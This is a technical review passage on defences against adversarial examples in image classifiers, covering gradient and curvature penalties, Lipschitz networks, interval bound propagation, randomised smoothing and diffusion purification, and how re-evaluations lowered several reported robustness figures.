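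Ross and Doshi-Velez tested a squared ℓ2 penalty as a defence, using small networks on MNIST, SVHN and a collection of letters. Their models resisted FGSM examples made for other models, and at large perturbation budgets they usually resisted them better than models trained on FGSM examples. But they seemed vulnerable to examples made for them specifically. The experiment is therefore evidence of resistance to transfer attacks, but provides little evidence of white-box robustness.

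Finlay and Oberman made the penalty cheaper by replacing the second derivative with a finite difference:

‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂² ≈ ( (ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h )²

Here d is the direction of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and h is 0.01. For an ℓ∞ budget, d is the sign of the gradient divided by the square root of the number of input values. On CIFAR-10, moving an image by h times d changes each pixel value by about a twentieth of one brightness level, which is far too little to work as an attack.

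They ran several attacks, including one that uses no gradients, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept the strongest attack for each image. The table shows their error rates as accuracies.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, weak | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, strong | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
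| 7-step adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| 7-step adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman say adversarial training beats the gradient penalty by about five points. Against attacks of size 8/255, that is true only of the model adversarially trained at 2/255, while the model trained at 8/255 leads by almost 13 points. The penalty's main benefit here is halving the training time. On ImageNet, their strongest penalty kept the right class among the model's top five answers for 47% of attacked images at 2/255, but for only 4% at 8/255.

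### Penalising curvature

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) studied the error of the linear approximation and found that adversarial training makes the loss much closer to linear around each image. With perturbations of up to 4/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning on adversarial examples, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, so PGD's extra steps helped the attacker much less.

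Curvature in the loss brings the decision boundary closer. In one dimension, suppose the loss has a slope of 1 and must rise by 1 before the answer changes. With no curvature, the attacker has to move a distance of 1. With a second derivative of 4, the distance falls to 0.5, and with a second derivative of 12, it falls to 0.33.

Their method, CURE, penalises the change in the gradient over a short step:

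‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where z points in the direction of the FGSM step. CURE is a borderline case among defences without adversarial examples, because it evaluates gradients at a point shifted in an attack direction. But it never trains the model to classify that shifted image, and it doesn't search for a change that fools the model.

Twenty epochs of fine-tuning with CURE gave a WideResNet-28-10 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.4% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered robust accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.5%, so neither check suggested gradient masking. Croce and Hein later measured 83.11% clean accuracy and 38.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The drop of 2.9 points is about the same as for the 2017 adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues, which has 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. CURE's robustness is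 therefore real but lower than that model's.

### Gradient penalties with smooth activations

The strongest result for a gradient penalty comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They used almost exactly the first-order formula, with double backpropagation:

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

Here σ = 0.225 converts the budget to the scale of the network's inputs. The network was a Swin transformer, trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs from an ordinary pre-trained model. It was compared with 3-step adversarial training from the same kind of start. Robust accuracy was measured under AutoAttack.

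| Budget | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 77.78% | 77.20% | −0.58 |
| 1/255 | 72.04% | 72.46% | 0.42 |
| 2/255 | 66.20% | 67.38% | 1.18 |
| 4/255 | 51.58% | 56.12% | 4.54 |

Ordinary training takes 2 passes per batch, counting forward and backward passes separately. Training with the penalty takes 5, and adversarial training takes 8. The measured times were 0.75, 1.85 and 2.94 seconds per batch, respectively. One-step adversarial training would take only 4 passes, but it led to catastrophic overfitting in the same setting, and even before that it was slightly less robust than training with the penalty. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

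Each doubling of the budget multiplies the gap by three or four. The first-order derivation would predict roughly this, because the error of a linear approximation to a smooth curve quadruples when the distance doubles. At the clean images, the two models have nearly the same average gradient size and curvature. Along the path of an attack, both rise faster in the penalised model, which was trained only on clean images. Under 100-step PGD, the gap stayed below ten points for budgets up to 32/255. The adversarially trained model used a budget of 4/255 in training, so one trained at 1/255 or 2/255 might have led by more at those budgets.

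Earlier penalties had done badly on ImageNet, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute mainly to the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit of a network. The usual choice, ReLU, turns negative signals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The Swin transformer uses GeLU, which has a similar shape without the sharp corner at zero, and SiLU is also smooth. The researchers swapped the activation in a ResNet-50 and trained each version in both ways.

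| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Training cannot use a gradient penalty to adjust the bias b of a single unit with output max(0, wx + b). The unit's gradient with respect to x is w when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so a slight change in b has no effect on the gradient unless it switches the unit on or off. Training follows derivatives, and the derivative of the penalty with respect to b is zero on both sides of that jump. With a smooth activation, the unit's gradient changes gradually with b, so training can control it.

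Finlay and Oberman's networks did use ReLUs, with moderate success. Their finite difference compares the loss at two separate points, so it includes the effect of some of the corners between them. This may explain why their training did not fail in the same way.

Small gradients have often been a sign of gradient masking, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran most of the standard checks for it, and none of the results suggests masking. Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew. Doubling the steps of AutoAttack's gradient attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding two more attacks lowered it by 0.08. As expected for a model with useful gradients, PGD was stronger when run directly on the target, leaving 54% accuracy, than when its examples were transferred from the adversarially trained model, which left 63.6%.

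The evidence on CIFAR-10 is weaker. At 8/255, a small network trained with the penalty reached 77.7% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy, compared with 69.8% and 42.1% for 3-step adversarial training. That baseline is poor, since Wang and colleagues' plain ResNet-18 reached 82.9% and 46.7%.

Training the gradients of the class scores to line up with the edges in each image, without limiting the gradients' size, gave 76.8% clean and 35.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, so the pattern of the gradient matters as well as its size. Jacobian adversarially regularised networks, a separate method, are also trained to have gradients that look like images.

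### Lipschitz networks

A gradient penalty acts only at the training images. A Lipschitz constant limits the rate of change everywhere. A network F has Lipschitz constant K if, for every pair of inputs,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ K‖x − x′‖₂

where F(x) is the list of class scores. Let the margin be the highest score minus the second highest. If the list of scores moves by a distance r, the margin shrinks fastest when the top score falls by r/√2 and the runner-up rises by r/√2, which closes the gap by √2 · r. The answer therefore cannot change within the radius

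margin / (√2 · K)

For a margin of 0.8 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the radius is 0.8/1.414, or about 0.57. No perturbation smaller than this can change the predicted class, though that class may be wrong. One ordinary pass through the network gives the scores, so the certificate needs almost no extra computation at test time.

Robustness depends on the network's Lipschitz constant as well as its margin. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

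Multiplying the layers' constants gives an easy upper bound on K. For a linear layer, the constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. But the bound can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the bound is 4. With ten such pairs, the bound is about a million, and the certified radius is too small to be useful.

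Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. They rotate or reflect their input without stretching or shrinking it, so each has a constant of exactly 1 and so does any stack of them. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to build layers with a known constant:

- Add a penalty that pulls each weight matrix W towards WᵀW = I, the condition for being orthogonal. This is simple, but the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal.
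- Compute the weights from unconstrained parameters through a formula that always gives a valid matrix. One such formula is exp(θ − θᵀ), which in two dimensions is a rotation, with θ setting the angle.
- Start with orthogonal matrices and change the optimiser so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

ReLU, a common function between layers, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it sets negative signals to zero and so shrinks many differences. Lipschitz networks often use functions that preserve length instead, such as one that sorts the signals in small groups. Standard attention, the mechanism in transformers that weights parts of the input by how they relate to each other, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built variants that do, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

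A Lipschitz constant of 1 alone would give correct certificates, but only for tiny perturbations, so training has to enlarge the margins. A common method subtracts √2 · K · ε from the true class's score before computing cross-entropy. The model then gets a low loss only if the true class wins by more than the margin needed for a certificate at ε.

### The best certified results

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies for Lipschitz networks. Its optimiser keeps the network's matrices orthogonal. The network also replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some of the signals one position sideways, up or down, because a shift preserves length exactly. The table compares it on CIFAR-10 with BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). The last three columns give certified accuracy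 at each ℓ2 radius.

| Model | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Generated images help here for the same reason they help in adversarial training. When Hu and colleagues trained larger networks without them, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy eventually fell.

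On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion weights has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Its certified accuracy is only 0.5 points higher than that of BRONet trained with generated images, though Hu and colleagues describe the improvement as 3 points. The gain is clearer at a radius of 1, the usual test for randomised smoothing, where certified accuracy rose from 14.2% to 22.4%, but clean accuracy was only 41.0%.

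These radii are small, the largest in the table being 0.42. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench average 76.4% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, though this accuracy is not proven. The certificates also guarantee little against ℓ∞ attacks. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and even the radius of 0.57 from the example covers an ℓ∞ change of only 2.6/255. BRONet, trained without generated images, had 68.8% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 and 21.0% at 8/255.

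### When a certificate is wrong

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it is inexact or flawed. Some programs estimate a layer's spectral norm by repeated multiplication, which approaches the true value from below. If they stop at 0.95 when the true value is 1, they report a radius of 0.60 instead of the 0.57 in the example, and the extra 0.03 is unproven. Brau and colleagues cite a flawed implementation that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius.

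Rounding can make a certificate false, because the theorem concerns exact numbers and computers store approximate ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates even from a formally verified program that calculates in exact arithmetic, because the network itself still rounds. Someone who controls the weights can exploit this to get false certificates for ordinary test images at standard perturbation sizes. Murray's correction keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs. This correction seems necessary for a model from an untrusted supplier.

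### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives certificates for ℓ∞ budgets. It starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of every signal in the network, layer by layer. For a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, the rule is

new centre = W · centre + b

new half-width = |W| · half-width

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU is then applied to both ends of each range.

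Take the inputs (0.60, 0.40) with ε = 0.03, and a layer with two units:

z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.9

The centres are 0.20 and 0.10, and both half-widths are 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06. So z₁ lies between 0.14 and 0.26, and z₂ between 0.04 and 0.16. ReLU changes nothing because all these values are positive. The final score is z₁ − z₂, and a positive score means "dog". IBP's lower bound on the score is 0.14 − 0.16 = −0.02, so IBP cannot certify the answer.

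The answer is safe, because substituting the formulas gives z₁ − z₂ = 0.9 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.04 within the budget. IBP fails to prove this because it treats the two ranges as independent. Its lower bound combines a low x₁ in one unit with a high x₁ in the other, which can't both occur in the same image. In this example IBP can certify budgets up to 0.025, half the true limit of 0.05.

IBP training computes the lowest margin that the bounds allow over each wrong class and uses these margins in the cross-entropy loss, which gives an upper bound on the worst loss within the budget. Finding the bounds requires no attack and takes about as much computation as two forward passes. But the ranges are extremely wide in an untrained network, so training is unstable unless ε rises slowly from zero.

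### CROWN-IBP

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combined IBP with a tighter bound called CROWN. CROWN works backwards from the final score and substitutes each layer's formula into the next, as in the calculation that gave 0.9 − 2x₂. Where a ReLU might be on or off, CROWN bounds it with two straight lines, one above and one below. Applying CROWN to every layer is too slow for training large networks, so CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the ranges inside the network and makes a single backward calculation for the final scores. The computation needed for this backward step grows with the number of classes.

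The loss can also include ordinary cross-entropy on clean images, with a weight κ that changes during training. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Method | κ, start to end | Clean | Certified | Under 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 to 0 | 40.59% | 28.78% | 31.04% |
| IBP | 1 to 0 | 41.57% | 29.19% | 31.27% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1 to 0.5 | 54.53% | 30.45% | 34.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1 to 0 | 44.73% | 32.24% | 34.29% |
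| CROWN-IBP | 0 to 0 | 45.98% | 33.06% | 34.58% |

In the last two rows, certified accuracy is within about two points of accuracy under PGD, so a better proof could raise it by at most that much. The weakness is the model itself, which misclassifies more than half of the clean images. At 2/255, the method did much better, with 71.5% clean and 54.0% certified accuracy.

CROWN's usually tighter bound can be worse than IBP's by the end of training. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues verified a small IBP-trained network at 8/255, IBP certified 26.7% of the images and CROWN only 17.3%, because training had shaped the network to suit the bound used in its loss. CROWN-IBP therefore starts training at 8/255 with the CROWN bound, for stability, and gradually switches to IBP alone.

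### Adding attacks to certified training

IBP overestimates the worst loss and PGD underestimates it, so newer methods aim for something in between. Because they run attacks during training, they no longer belong among defences without adversarial examples. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes three:

- SABR runs an attack, then applies IBP to a small box around the adversarial example instead of the whole permitted region.
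- TAPS splits the network in two and uses IBP for the first part and adversarial training for the second.
- MTL-IBP adds the two losses, as (1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP.

In the two-input example, the worst case is x₂ = 0.43. For a box that contains this value, centred on (0.60, 0.42) with a half-width of 0.01, IBP gives a lowest score of 0.02, which is closer to the true 0.04 than the −0.02 for the whole region. Training on the small box tends to shrink the network's weights less, which can allow higher clean accuracy. But a bound on the small box proves nothing about the rest of the region, so the finished model needs a separate verifier. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the usual choice is branch-and-bound, which splits uncertain ReLUs into an "on" case and an "off" case and bounds each separately.

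The next table puts the CROWN-IBP results beside figures collected in the BRONet paper. STAPS combines SABR and TAPS.

| Method | Budget | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 71.5% | 54.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 62.6% |
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8% | 62.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 46.0% | 33.1% |
| IBP, later version | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.3% |
| TAPS | 8/255 | 49.1% | 34.6% |
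| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.3% |

At 2/255, the newer methods gain about eight points in both clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, SABR has three points more clean accuracy than a well-tuned IBP, but no more certified accuracy. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models keep more than 73% accuracy at 8/255 under every attack tried so far, so certified accuracy is still only about half of the robust accuracy measured by attacks.

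Some of the gain at 2/255 comes from stronger verifiers rather than better training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) retrained several of these methods with the same software. It notes that SABR's published results use complete verification, which is slower but can prove more than a single pass of bounds. CROWN-IBP's figures come from its own quick bounds, and a complete verifier might have certified more of the same model's answers.

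## Adding noise and removing it: randomised smoothing and purification

Lipschitz networks and IBP get their certificates by calculating bounds through the layers, so they work well only for networks built or trained to keep those bounds tight. Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier, because it only counts the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an image. Purification also adds noise to the image, but then removes it, along with as much of the attacker's change as possible.

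### A majority vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with a base classifier and turn it into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the base classifier gives most often when Gaussian noise alters the image. The noise changes every number in the image independently, by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The procedure is as follows:

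1. Train the base classifier on labelled images, adding fresh noise of size σ to each one. No attack is involved.
2. At test time, classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class, A.
3. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
4. Use the count to calculate a lower bound p on the true probability that a noisy copy gets the answer A. The calculation allows a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong.
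5. If p is above ½, return A with the ℓ2 radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of the area under a bell curve to lie to its left. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

An attacker who moves the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ too. Given the votes for the original image, the shift does most damage if the base classifier has a straight decision boundary perpendicular to δ. The share of votes for A then falls to

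Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 61% of the votes, down from 90%, and a change of length 0.64 could leave it with 50%. A straight boundary is the worst case, and any other leaves A with more votes, so A keeps its majority for any change shorter than 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the votes alone, because the real boundary might be straight.

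As with Lipschitz certificates, the guarantee is much weaker against ℓ∞ attacks. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers an ℓ∞ change of only 0.64/√3,072, or about 3/255. Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

### What the votes cost

The number of copies limits the certified radius. If 9,100 of 10,000 copies are classified as A, the lower bound on p is about 0.90 and the radius is 0.64. If 91 of 100 are, the bound is only 0.79 and the radius is 0.40. Even if all 10,000 copies are classified as A, the bound is only 0.9993, so no image can have a certified radius above 3.2σ. Reaching 4σ takes about 100,000 copies.

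Certifying one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image and was 65% accurate, although the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the classifier abstain more often by bringing the vote close to a tie, even with a change smaller than the certified radius.

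Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more copies. The second point seems overstated. In the example with 9,100 votes, cutting the permitted error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius only from 0.64 to 0.63, and the largest certifiable radius from 3.2σ to 3.0σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to the permitted error rate.

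*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, published in 2026, makes certification nearly ten times faster. It replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. Unless the bound also covers the approximation's error, the resulting radius is an estimate for the real network, whereas the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies exactly to any network.

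Raising the noise level σ allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the best model for a radius of 0.5 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy. The best model for a radius of 3 had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy.

SmoothAdv combines randomised smoothing with adversarial training. It trains the base classifier on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier, which raises certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43.0% to 57.6% on CIFAR-10. Because SmoothAdv runs an attack during training, it isn't one of the defences that use no adversarial examples.

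### Certificates from a ready-made denoiser

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues had to train their own. Denoised smoothing avoids the need to train a new classifier by putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary one. The theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so it also holds for the denoiser and classifier combined.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser, since it has already learned to remove noise at every level. At step t, the model's noisy images consist of the original multiplied by √αₜ plus noise of variance 1 − αₜ. To use it for smoothing, they choose the step at which

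σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ

with σ measured on the model's own pixel scale. They then multiply the noisy copy by √αₜ, run the denoiser once and pass the result to the classifier. The voting and the certificate are the same as before. Both networks were publicly available, and neither needed further training.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the same model's clean accuracy in brackets. Each entry uses the noise level that works best at that radius.

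| ℓ2 radius | Training on noisy images | SmoothAdv | Diffusion denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 56% (65%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.5 | 29% (57%) | 37% (54%) | 38.1% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 27% (40%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 20% (40%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

The denoiser has a large lead at a radius of 0.5 and much higher clean accuracy. Part of the gain comes from a better classifier, which has 305 million weights and learned from extra data. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on the standard images had 55.7% certified accuracy at that radius, compared with 63.0% for one pre-trained on a larger collection. Fine-tuning on denoised images raised these figures to 63.8% and 65.5%.

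At a radius of 1, the ImageNet model has 54.3% certified accuracy, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt. But each certificate for the ImageNet model takes 10,000 passes through two large networks, while LipNeXt's takes a single pass and has no statistical error. The paper reports that denoising and classifying take 1.5 seconds per image, in batches of 32. At that rate, one certificate would take over four hours, or about eight minutes if the figure is for a whole batch. On CIFAR-10, the method processes 825 noisy copies per second, so the 100,000 copies for one certificate take about two minutes.

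Diffusion models were also better denoisers than networks trained for one noise level. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly classified 72.3% of images cleaned by a standard diffusion model and 60.1% of those cleaned by a model trained only on that noise level.

Running the denoiser once was also more accurate than the usual gradual process, which adds fresh noise after each step and so loses information about the original. The gradual process produces sharper pictures, but some of the detail is invented and may belong to another class. A version of the gradual process that adds no fresh noise was more accurate still. At σ = 1 it raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it took 35 passes through the diffusion model instead of one.

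Heavy noise is the main obstacle to covering the standard ℓ∞ budget. To certify a radius of 1.74 with σ = 1, the classifier must give the same answer on about 96% of the noisy copies. After one-step denoising, even the better CIFAR-10 classifier was right on only about half of the noisy copies on average.

Later work fine-tunes the classifier to reduce the effect of the denoiser's mistakes. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to leave out denoised images that no longer show their original class. It reports higher certified accuracy than all earlier denoised smoothing methods.

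In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) draw random noise, adjust it with a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the result. On ImageNet this gave 74% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 29% at a radius of 3, compared with 68% and 22% after fine-tuning on ordinary random noise. These are the highest ImageNet figures here at both radii, but they come from only 100 images, so the 74% has a standard error of more than four points. The method also brings an attack back into training, although the attack searches over the noise rather than over changes to the image.

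### Diffusion purification step by step

Purification keeps the noise and the denoiser but drops the vote. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure:

1. Choose a noise level t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise).
2. Add that much noise to the incoming image, whether or not anyone has attacked it.
3. Run the diffusion model in reverse from t* to 0, removing a little of the noise at each of many small steps.
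4. Give the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier.

The choice of t* matters most. Too little noise leaves the attacker's change in place, and too much destroys the features that identify the class. Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. With the usual noise schedule, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 43 brightness steps, compared with the attacker's limit of 8. For ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, they needed a slightly higher t* of 0.15.

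The purifier needs no labels or adversarial examples, because a diffusion model learns only to remove noise that has been added to clean images. The classifier trains on labelled images as usual. One purifier can therefore protect several classifiers, and nobody has to decide in advance which attack to defend against.

DiffPure comes with two theorems, but neither is a certificate. One proves that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images, which doesn't guarantee that any particular image will get the right label. The other bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, one term of that bound is already about 27, while an attack at 8/255 has a length of about 3.5 on the same scale. The theorem also doesn't cover how the classifier responds to a change of that size. Smoothing gets its guarantee by counting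 thousands of votes, which DiffPure doesn't do.

### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure reached 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, with 89.02% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained model with the same network and no extra data reached 65.24% robust accuracy. DiffPure also seemed to resist several kinds of attack. With a ResNet-50, it kept 70.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, 70.9% under an ℓ2 attack and 55.0% under an attack that bends the image slightly. A model adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%.

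All these figures depend on how well the attack could compute gradients through the purifier. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values from every denoising step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and stores almost nothing. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

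In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked DiffPure using a surrogate that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. They ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs (EOT). When they tested the resulting images on the real defence, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.84%.

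They re-tested three other purifiers whose designers had tested them with BPDA, which replaces the purifier's gradient with a simple approximation. Two of these, ADP and GDMP, denoise with generative models, and the third, DISCO, predicts the clean colour of each pixel.

| Defence | Earlier type of attack | Accuracy under it | With gradients through the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | PGD and EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.38% | 46.84% |
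| ADP | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | 0.00% |

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that BPDA's usual approximation, the identity function, works for blurring and JPEG compression but not for diffusion purifiers, which noticeably change even clean images.

The weaker attack, BPDA, gave misleading results for GDMP, which steers the denoising so that the result stays close to the incoming image. Under BPDA, accuracy was about 75% with or without this guidance. With better gradients, it was 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% with the standard form and 6.9% with another form. Guidance plausibly lowers accuracy because the incoming image contains the attacker's change, and staying close to that image helps preserve the change.

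In DiffPure's own experiments, a version that added no noise while denoising had 39.9% robust accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the random version, although their clean accuracies were similar. Nie and colleagues concluded that randomness protects the model. But the random version's robust accuracy later fell to about 47%, so most of the gap probably came from the difficulty of attacking the random version.

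The choice of attack can even change whether purification or adversarial training appears more robust. Lee and Kim proposed a stronger purifier that cleans each image eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and takes a vote over ten runs of this process. The table compares it with an adversarially trained model that uses the same network, a WideResNet-28-10.

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD (with EOT for the purifier) |
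|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-stage purifier | 90.2% | 70.5% | 55.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.5% | 63.4% | 66.0% |

The purifier is seven points more accurate than adversarial training under AutoAttack but ten points less accurate under PGD. Accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so a fair comparison uses the lower figure for each defence. On that basis, adversarial training is ahead by 63.4% to 55.8%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the purifier did slightly better than an adversarially trained ResNet-50 under PGD, with 42.2% against 39.1%. The purifier is also very slow, since by its published settings it runs the CIFAR-10 diffusion model 4,700 times to classify one image.

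### Attacks and replies since 2023

The surrogate is still an approximation, so later attacks tried to compute the true gradient. One way is gradient checkpointing, which takes longer because it stores only some of the signals and recomputes the rest when needed. *DiffAttack* (2023) addressed the same problems of memory, randomness and vanishing or exploding gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) provides exact gradients for purifiers that work in many random steps.

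The estimates for DiffPure have stayed well below the original figure. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-evaluation that found 45.83%. *ADBM* (2024) argues that the earlier tests, including Lee and Kim's, were still too weak. Its own tests varied the amount of noise:

| Noise steps | 100 | 120 | 140 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.4% | 91.0% | 89.5% | 87.9% |
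| Robust accuracy | 42.2% | 44.5% | 48.4% | 49.0% |

DiffPure is therefore about as robust as a plain adversarially trained ResNet-18, whose robust accuracy Wang and colleagues measured at 46.7%, and it has higher clean accuracy. This is a good result for a defence trained without attacks, but DiffPure's robust accuracy is more than 20 points below that of the best adversarially trained models.

These tests need a lot of computation, which helps explain why the first figure lasted. With 200 steps and 20 random runs per step, the attacker computes 4,000 gradients through the whole defence for each image. Many papers therefore test only 512 images, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points. *Keep It Real* (2025) tried to reduce the computation by training a small network to imitate a diffusion purifier, but the network missed much of the purifier's randomness and the attack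 failed. A direct attack on a weaker purifier with nine denoising steps succeeded, but took two days on two large graphics processors.

Evaluations of new purifiers now usually use better attacks. *NADD* (2026), which amplifies the noise, follows Lee and Kim's protocol. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200-step PGD with 20 random runs and exact gradients, because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. But it still uses AutoAttack for its comparison with adversarial training and calls this fair, although Lee and Kim's results suggest that the comparison favours the purifier.

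Recent work also still uses the old figures as baselines. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) compares its model's 76.63% with 71.29% for DiffPure, using a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. DiffPure scored more than 20 points lower in the re-evaluations.

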